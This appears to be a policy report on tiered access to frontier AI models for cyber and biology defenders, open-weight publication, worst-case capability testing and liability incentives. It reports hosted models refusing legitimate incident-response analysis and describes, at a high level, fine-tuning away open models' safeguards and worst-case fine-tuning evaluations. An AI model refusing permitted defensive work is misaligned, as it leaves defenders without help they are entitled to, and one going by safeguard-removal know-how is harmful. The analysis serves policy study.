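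The provider then matches the safeguards to the user in one of two ways. The first is to run a single set of weights and change the filters around it, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards lowered the score on one scientific research benchmark only from 75.3% to 74.6%, which suggests that few of those tasks triggered them.

The other way is to train a separate model that refuses less. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model trained not to refuse sophisticated questions in its field, with customer vetting as the main safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone build a biological weapon, but no automated monitor blocks suspicious answers in real time. Someone who passed the vetting with a plausible story might get a dangerous answer before OpenAI noticed.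 Turning that answer into a weapon would still take laboratory work, so an investigation might come in time to prevent it.

Approved users have to protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a login gets the same access. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will ban long-lived keys. Red Team organisations must also run background checks and use devices they control.

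People at Anthropic review the activity that its automated systems flag. The records it keeps for this create a risk, since a security team's requests may describe unfixed flaws. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping. Anthropic is also developing a system that would run its automated checks on records stored in the customer's infrastructure.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant in depth with the US government.

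Finally, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Kembery and Reed wanted companies to commit in advance to the conditions for both granting and revoking access. Anthropic's published rules now come close to that for admission but are much vaguer about removal. Some vagueness is reasonable, because an exact list of triggers would help abusers avoid removal. But it also makes planning harder for honest users, who can lose access through no fault of their own. The June shutdown of Mythos 5 frustrated cybersecurity customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported.

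### Who should get which capability?

Differential access is tiered access designed to help defenders more than attackers. In *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) summarises its framework for this approach. The developer first assesses what its model could do for attackers and defenders, including capabilities others might add through fine-tuning or extra tools. It then sets a goal, such as giving vulnerability researchers early access. It rates possible recipients by how securely they could use the model and how much society or the wider security system depends on them.

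After making those judgements, the developer chooses one of three approaches. It can promote access to a low-risk capability by spreading it widely and encouraging important defenders to adopt it. It can manage access to a medium-risk capability by controlling who gets it and seeking out the most important defenders. Or it can deny access by default, with exceptions for selected defenders. IAPS reserves this last approach for hacking abilities comparable to a nation state's.

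Anthropic has moved from denial by default towards managed access for its Mythos models. In April it chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Since October, independent researchers with paid accounts have also been able to apply for access to newer Mythos models.

The two tests for choosing defenders can conflict. A regional hospital is vital to its patients but may have nobody who can run a hacking model safely. IAPS wants governments to help such organisations with grants, training and technical assistance. Without that help, developers following the framework would tend to pick defenders that are already strong.

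Toh and Jain propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes set tiers of access, named for how people use AI. AI for Learning would be open to nearly everyone, even anonymously. AI for Exploration would serve research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use Full-Scale Frontier AI, and every use would be traceable to an accountable party.

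A regulator would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. A homework tutor built on a frontier model would therefore go in the frontier tier because of its capability, even though its purpose is harmless.

The IAPS framework focuses on who gets an advantage, while Toh and Jain's focuses mainly on how dangerous the system is. With common tiers, defenders would not have to prove themselves separately to each company. Sellers would also no longer choose their own customers, though governments might not choose better.

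But the tiers look too coarse for the models of late 2026. Toh and Jain say that a system that works for long periods and has authority to act outside itself should be pushed towards the frontier tier, even if its other abilities are modest. Many coding agents in ordinary commercial use fit that description. The tiers also apply to whole systems, while Anthropic can relax a single safeguard for one team and keep the rest. A regulator could borrow this more selective approach, but it would need to revise its rules about as often as companies release models.

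### Three programmes from 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the best-known case of differential access. Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview so they could search their software for flaws. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

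In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had software that could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The October changes moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, relies more on applications for access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations in April, eight of them banks or investment companies. OpenAI also gave the American and British government testers a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

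OpenAI now divides approved users into two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals of defensive work on several general models, but the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations and reduces refusals on those newest models too. It also includes the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the stronger GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval.

OpenAI limits access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in a similar way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher among the model's first users. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff. OpenAI's *Request access* adds that they needed a named person accountable for safety and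 a way to report misconduct.

GPT-Rosalind now has two levels as well, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery level is for everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research level is for frontier biology and requires a further review.

| Programme | Who was admitted | Main test | What they could use | Numbers disclosed |
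|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Makers and maintainers of critical software; later more power, water and health organisations | Harm that an attack on them could cause, plus security requirements | Mythos Preview, then newer Mythos models | About 50 organisations at first, about 200 after June |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Companies, security firms and individual researchers | Identity, authorised security work and account security | General models that refuse less; specialised models for some organisations | 17 organisations named in April |
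| GPT-Rosalind | Drug companies, research institutes, government bodies and US university labs | Beneficial research, oversight and controlled access | Biology models with safeguards set by tier | Four customers named at launch |

Neither of OpenAI's April announcements gives a total, so we can't tell from them how selective its programmes were. Glasswing's numbers are clearer. Its main criterion is how many people an attack could hurt, which is a sensible way to allocate a few places because a fix in a widely used operating system also protects people outside the programme. Application-based access can reach defenders the company would not have thought to invite.

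### Has early access protected anyone?

By the time Anthropic announced Glasswing, maintainers had already fixed some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

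The wider record is much less encouraging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, only about 4% had a recorded fix by November, well after comparable open-weight models had appeared.

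The ledger doesn't prove that Glasswing failed. The two figures add up to about half of the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had reported finding by June, so the ledger probably leaves out many of their discoveries, perhaps including flaws that companies fixed in their own products. The 217 could also include the most dangerous flaws. But Commey points out that early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the model becomes public.

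Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced grants for open-source projects to fix flaws and automate the process in ways that others could copy.

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, points out that hospitals and utilities often can't stop their systems to install every update, so flaws may remain even after a fix is available. The paper proposes that national laboratories, AI developers and operators build tools that use intelligence about what attackers are doing to recommend other protections. This seems a better use of scarce staff than trying to fix every flaw the models find.

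### False refusals

Safeguards can also block defenders when they most need help. During Hugging Face's incident response, hosted models refused to analyse evidence of the attack, so responders used a self-hosted open-weight model instead. Such evidence often contains malicious code and stolen passwords, so a filter can easily mistake an investigator for an attacker.

One case can't show how often this happens, or whether open-weight models help defenders more than they help attackers, who can download the same files. It also doesn't show that tiered access can't work, because vetting is meant to remove such refusals for people with a good reason to ask. Even combined with the VulnCheck count, it can't settle whether selective access protects people better than open release, because nobody can observe how the same months would have gone under the other policy.

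A security team would be wise to arrange access before an attack, because even Anthropic's target of two days is too long for a company with an intruder in its network. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work, so a tested open-weight model would be a sensible backup. The team could also use that model to analyse sensitive evidence without sending it to another company.

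More precise filters would reduce false refusals for everyone, including people who never apply. Appeals would help applicants who are wrongly rejected. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an apparent support reply told an applicant that people who fail verification cannot retry or appeal. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

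### Impostors and leaks

An identity check can establish that an applicant is a real person, but not what that person intends to do. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Vetting works best against opportunists. A petty criminal will struggle to produce a year-old business and two certified testers, but a foreign intelligence service could probably set up or buy a genuine security firm and wait until it qualified.

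Providers can limit the damage an impostor does by giving each user only the access their work requires, as Anthropic's tiers do. Monitoring can also detect customers whose requests don't match their stated purpose. But impostors are hard to tell from legitimate users in penetration testing, where the same attack is lawful or criminal depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Unless Anthropic checks individual tests, it is relying on the applicant's word that they were approved.

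Honest users can also give others access by losing a password or sharing their account. By default, Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 people in its Red Team tier and 25 in its Specialized tier. Even so, if about 200 Glasswing members each filled their 25 Specialized places, about 5,000 people would have the most permissive access. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, and both companies forbid customers from sharing their access without permission.

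Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that a restricted model is an attractive target and its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. A provider can cancel a stolen login, but a stolen list of flaws stays useful until someone fixes them. They want the US government to help secure the model's weights and the information that restricted-access programmes produce.

### Small and foreign defenders

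Glasswing covered about 200 organisations after its expansion, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. This shortfall affects defence as well as fairness. In Commey's model, a varied group of defenders has extra value because its members look after different software, languages and countries, which more copies of the same large security team wouldn't reach.

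Cost is one barrier to access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want programmes to include cheaper models too. Prices have since fallen by about two-thirds, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, after the credits ran out, to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. Even at the lower price, a small charity still needs someone who can judge what the model finds.

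An approved security firm can use the model on behalf of clients who would not pass the vetting themselves. Under Anthropic's rules for such services, clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar partner programme. This arrangement lets more defenders benefit from the model without giving each of them access to it. It also leaves them dependent on firms that may charge more than they can afford, and public grants would help most in those cases.

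Foreign defenders have a harder problem, because better paperwork may not get them access. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to American enterprise customers for almost five months, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only laboratories at US universities can apply. Glasswing has included foreign organisations since June, but Anthropic now reviews Specialized Access applicants with the US government.

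Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend that the US government negotiate guaranteed access for its agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure. Allied governments could seek similar agreements, but these would be only as reliable as American policy. For defenders whose government has no such agreement, an open-weight model may be the only strong model that no foreign company or government can cut off.

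## When should model weights be published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, both defenders and attackers get copies that nobody can take away. A mistaken decision to publish is therefore permanent, whereas a developer can undo most other mistakes about access within hours or weeks.

### What publication changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits and risks of open models to the same five properties. More people can get the model, they can customise it more freely, and they can run it on their own hardware. The developer can't withdraw it or see how people use it. A download site can delete the files, but people who already have them can keep sharing them. Customisation also lets people remove safeguards, because the further training that adapts a model to a new language can also train away its refusals.

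Local control matters most to organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, which can use an open model without sending records to its developer. Hugging Face's responders did this in July, when they analysed more than 17,000 recorded attacker events on their own copy of GLM-5.2. Researchers with their own copy can also examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas providers of closed models regularly retire old versions.

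Open weights also let countries and companies build on a model they could not afford to train. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional projects based wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Kapoor and colleagues add that a variety of customised models could make society more resilient, because one flaw would be less likely to affect every service at once. But models adapted from the same original may share its flaws, which would reduce this benefit.

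Publishing weights doesn't provide everything that people want from openness. Without the training data, outsiders can't fully trace a model's biases or check whether it was trained on the test questions. Free access to weights also doesn't make anyone less dependent on the few companies that make chips. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also considers other ways to pursue the aims of open release. For example, a provider could let outside researchers inspect a hosted model's internals, though it would still choose the researchers and could end their access.

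### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. One is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
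| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface for requests and results | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Access for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The largest step is from an API to a download, because the developer then loses the power to monitor and withdraw the model.

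Access to a model can also widen over time, sometimes before its developer is ready. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer that plans a staged release therefore has to secure the weights as carefully as if it never meant to publish them.

### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of publication often argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. In Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing it, an analyst first defines a precise threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, because a category like "cyberattacks" covers too many different activities. The analyst then estimates how much of that harm happens anyway and how well existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, deal with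 it.

Only the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway should count against it. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little, but one that lets people produce abusive images faster than the police can investigate them adds a great deal. Anyone estimating the added harm also has to consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model, and state their assumptions. A developer choosing between an API and open weights should compare the harm expected from each, bearing in mind that an API's safeguards sometimes fail too.

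In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models could run on a phone, users could fine-tune them on a particular person, and good defences were scarce. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too.

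The judgement about software flaws is out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could attack a simulated corporate network from start to finish, though it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and the network had no active defenders. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Defenders did get Mythos Preview first, but recorded fixes have lagged far behind the flaws it found.

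Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more information relevant to biological weapons than the internet did. Both studies tested models that are now more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete analysis doesn't show that the risk is low, and they don't claim it does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has to prove their case before a release. Some of the co-authors worked at organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and may have been more willing than others to put the burden of proof on critics of open release.

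### Small steps and irreversible losses

Critics reply that many small increments can add up. Suppose each of ten successive releases increases the damage attackers can do by 5%. Each looks minor compared with the one before, but together they increase the damage by 63%. A developer that compares its model only with the latest open model will miss this total. It could instead compare the model with what people could do on a fixed date, or set an absolute limit on dangerous abilities. But the total will still grow if one company holds back while its rivals keep publishing, so this reply supports a common rule better than it supports unilateral caution.

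Irreversible losses also deserve extra weight, because a developer that waits can still publish later. In a hypothetical case, a release would bring benefits worth 10 but have a 10% chance of causing harm worth 50, so publishing now is worth 5 on average. If the developer first spends six months on tests that would reveal the danger, the benefits fall to 7, but it can cancel a harmful release. Waiting is then worth 90% of 7, or 6.3, which makes it the better choice even though publishing now is also worthwhile on average.

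The same arithmetic is a reason not to delay for its own sake. If the developer learned nothing in the six months, it would face the same gamble with smaller benefits, worth only 2 on average. Waiting also loses much of its value if a rival publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks and doesn't weigh them against the benefits of a release. A low estimate of marginal risk is therefore a good reason to publish a model's weights, but not a sufficient one if the model's abilities are still poorly understood.

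### How long developers have waited

Commey compares how long developers took to publish the weights of five models after announcing them. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were available on the day of the announcement. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered hosted access immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Commey chose these cases to illustrate different approaches, so they can't show whether developers in general are publishing weights sooner.

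OpenAI used GPT-2's nine-month staged release to study possible harms with outside partners. A frontier developer today would struggle to repeat this, because another developer would probably publish a comparable model within nine months.

The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out left time for an outside test, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before the release. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never managed to run code of its choice in 41 attempts to attack the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best models did so in about 20. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, and neither the British nor the American government had the power to make a Chinese company wait.

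K3 also shows that an organisation may be able to download a model but not run it. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run them, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. A small hospital could download the model but lack the hardware to run it. By contrast, the larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes.

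Most people who want to use a model as large as K3 have to go through a company that hosts it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models they are running, so a developer could work with them on some monitoring. This protection is temporary, since hardware gets cheaper and developers make smaller versions of their models, as DeepSeek did when it published six alongside R1.

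### Safeguards that experts can remove

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. A skilled attacker will do so, but someone who acts on impulse, or doesn't know how to fine-tune a model, may give up after a refusal. Commey considers default safeguards worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. Commey's illustrative figures are that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders, though nobody has measured either effect well.

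Safeguards deter casual users less once an expert uploads a copy of the model without them, because those users then only need to find the copy. Kapoor and colleagues describe this happening with image models, where one person's fine-tuned version made abuse much easier for everyone else. They think it is feasible to act against the distribution of models made specifically for abuse, even though nobody can recall the originals. Hosting companies could also refuse to run altered copies of very large models.

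A developer can instead weaken a dangerous ability before publishing the weights. Moonshot says it did this with K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Weakening one skill may therefore leave others that are enough for an intrusion. The value of this approach also depends on how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the weakened skill.

### Testing the worst case

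If anyone can retrain a published model, tests of the original may underestimate the harm people could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI addressed this before releasing gpt-oss, by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it. For biology, they rewarded the model for success at tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

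The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the retrained model, though Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss may have added slightly to what open models could already do.

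This procedure is good because it combines an absolute limit with a marginal comparison, so a series of small increases would eventually reach the limit. OpenAI also had better training tools than most attackers. But it could only test with the methods available in August 2025. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss today can use newer techniques and train on the answers of much stronger models, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if the result crosses the limit.

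The July 2026 results for Kimi K3 are more recent, but they come from less demanding tests. UK AISI and CAISI used a small set of tasks and tested the model while Moonshot was still hosting it, so the results are closer to a minimum estimate of its hacking ability than to a worst case. A malicious user with the weights could have trained it further for hacking.

### US and Chinese policy

The US government mostly encourages open weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted published weights from its licence requirement. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported open models. In a June 2026 national security memorandum, the president told agencies to prevent vendors from disabling systems the agencies depend on. Keeping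 model weights on their own computers can help agencies do this.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for testing frontier models before release, but exempted American open-weight models. The tests are voluntary and cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review an open model later if its abilities jumped.

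The exemption is hard to defend because published weights can't be recalled. A company can switch off a closed model if a problem turns up after release, so testing before release matters more for an open one. The best defence is that American open models trail the frontier and add little to what Chinese ones already offer. That may be true now, but a jump in ability might become clear only after publication, when a review could no longer affect the release.

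The United States has not banned Chinese open models either. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that it had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List (which restricts exports to named foreign organisations) over alleged distillation. It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

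In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently found the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict publication, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for restrictions.

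On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

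China's draft export rules cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exclude access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners access to a model it was not free to send abroad. If officials treated a worldwide download as an export, the rules could push Chinese developers towards hosted access. The draft had not stopped open releases by 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, Chinese companies have warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users.

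### Where the developers stand

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page offers the full weights for research and deployment under the company's own licence. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights too, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

American developers are more divided. Anthropic wants controls that get stricter as models become more capable, and keeps its frontier models hosted. OpenAI also hosts its frontier models but has published weaker ones such as gpt-oss. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open weights, now takes a similar approach. It has published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement that Meta's frontier model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in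 its current form.

Meta still opposes early legal limits. In July it signed an open letter with Nvidia and Palantir against "premature restrictions", which the signatories said could drive users to Chinese systems (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Hedlin also worries about China but wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. That would give users an alternative, but it would not affect the Chinese weights already in circulation.

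### What should change each side's mind

People who want to withhold a model should reconsider if others can already download one that does the same dangerous task about as well. They should also reconsider if a worst-case version of the model stays below an absolute limit, or if small defenders can show that open models helped them fix serious flaws that closed developers' selected partners had missed.

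People who favour publication should reconsider if a worst-case version of a model lets unskilled people do severe harm they could not do with existing models or a search engine. The case for waiting is especially strong where defenders can't respond quickly. A software company can send out an update within days, but a new pathogen could spread for months before a vaccine was ready. Supporters should also reconsider if investigators repeatedly trace serious attacks to published weights, or if comparison with a fixed date shows that small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

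Both sides can give different answers for different models. Özcan and colleagues favour tiers of release between fully open and fully closed. A company can also publish a small model while hosting a larger one. Commey suggests that developers state in advance what would make them review a decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users are removing safeguards, or defenders failing to put promised protections in place. New foreign weights would usually favour publication, while cheap, widespread removal of safeguards would count against it. A developer that has already published a model's weights can apply what it learns only to its next model.

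## Which incentives change what developers do?

When a developer chooses between hosting a model and publishing its weights, the most profitable choice may be too closed or too open for everyone else. Governments can correct this with penalties and rewards, but only if the sums are large enough to influence companies competing for a huge market.

### Errors in both directions

Hosting a model protects subscription income, keeps users dependent on the provider and gives the provider data on how they use the model. As Commey points out, the company keeps these gains whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. It doesn't bear the losses from attacks that defenders could have prevented if they had the weights, so it may restrict a model too much. Publishing the weights can also be profitable. Free weights can undercut a rival's paid product, attract outside programmers or make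 the company's model an industry standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

Commey defines a developer's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it has to pay for. In an invented example, hosting a model would earn its developer $5 billion and benefit others by $4 billion. Publishing it would earn the developer $2 billion, benefit others by $12 billion and cause $3 billion of harm. Society would gain $11 billion from publication and $9 billion from hosting, but the developer would host the model because that earns it more. Making the developer pay for the harm would reduce its payoff from publishing and so strengthen its preference for hosting.

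Suppose that publishing a model would earn the developer $6 billion by undercutting a rival, benefit others by $4 billion and cause $9 billion of harm. Society would gain only $1 billion, but the developer would publish unless it had to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. A penalty can stop such a release. To get a developer to share a model that it profits from withholding, someone has to pay it for the benefits to other people.

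The race between developers makes either kind of incentive more expensive. If leading the market is worth $50 billion to a company, a delay that lowers its chance of leading by one percentage point costs it $500 million in expectation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about 150% of its revenue. Trout doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. This is only an intuition, but OpenAI's spending makes it plausible.

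The companies leading a race may also be the ones that most underestimate its dangers, because more cautious rivals hold back. Each company also has reason to do less safety research than the industry needs, because rivals can copy that research without paying for it.

### Why liability falls short

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. A $30 million precaution that halved the chance would cut the expected harm to society from $100 million to $50 million. But because the developer can't pay more than it has, its own expected bill would fall only from $20 million to $10 million. It would decline the precaution because it would be spending $30 million to save $10 million.

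Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court might order. In this example, the precaution would be worth its cost only if the developer could pay more than $60 billion. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill, while many start-ups could not. Those judgements use finances from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what the start-ups could pay now. They are also little help in judging who could pay for a $100 billion disaster, which would strain the finances of even the largest companies.

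The calculation assumes that victims would win in court. Under ordinary American negligence law, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not building or releasing the model doesn't count as such a precaution. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would save the developer just $5 million.

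Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. American courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Under strict liability, courts wouldn't have to decide whether the company was careful, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay in full.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, without specifying what would happen if they didn't. Legal experts cited in the article say there are few precedents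 for deciding how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave the model its instructions.

Some members of Congress want to write AI developers' liability into law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The early lawsuits concern harms on a much smaller scale. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes seven families who sued in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

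Even a strong liability law would miss some harms. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that claims over election misinformation are unlikely to succeed, and that a court may be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in the country. The gap for foreign developers is large because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Liability also has little influence on governments, which can often exempt themselves and care more about votes than damages.

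### What compulsory insurance would add

A government could make developers insure against harm that they can't pay for themselves. For example, a $30 million precaution might halve the expected loss from a possible $100 billion harm, from $100 million to $50 million. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion and charged exactly the expected loss, the precaution would lower the premium by $50 million, so the developer would spend the $30 million.

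Private insurers offer far less cover than that. Trout puts the limit for one company at about $20 billion, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts it in the low tens of billions. If the developer in the example added $20 billion of insurance to its own $20 billion, the precaution would save it and its insurer a combined $20 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

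Insurance is more useful against overconfidence. Suppose a different precaution costs $5 million and halves the chance of a $20 billion disaster. A developer that puts that chance at 1 in 100,000 would expect the precaution to save it only $100,000. An insurer that covers the full loss and puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could offer a $10 million discount for taking the precaution. The developer would then take it even if it thought the insurer had overestimated the risk.

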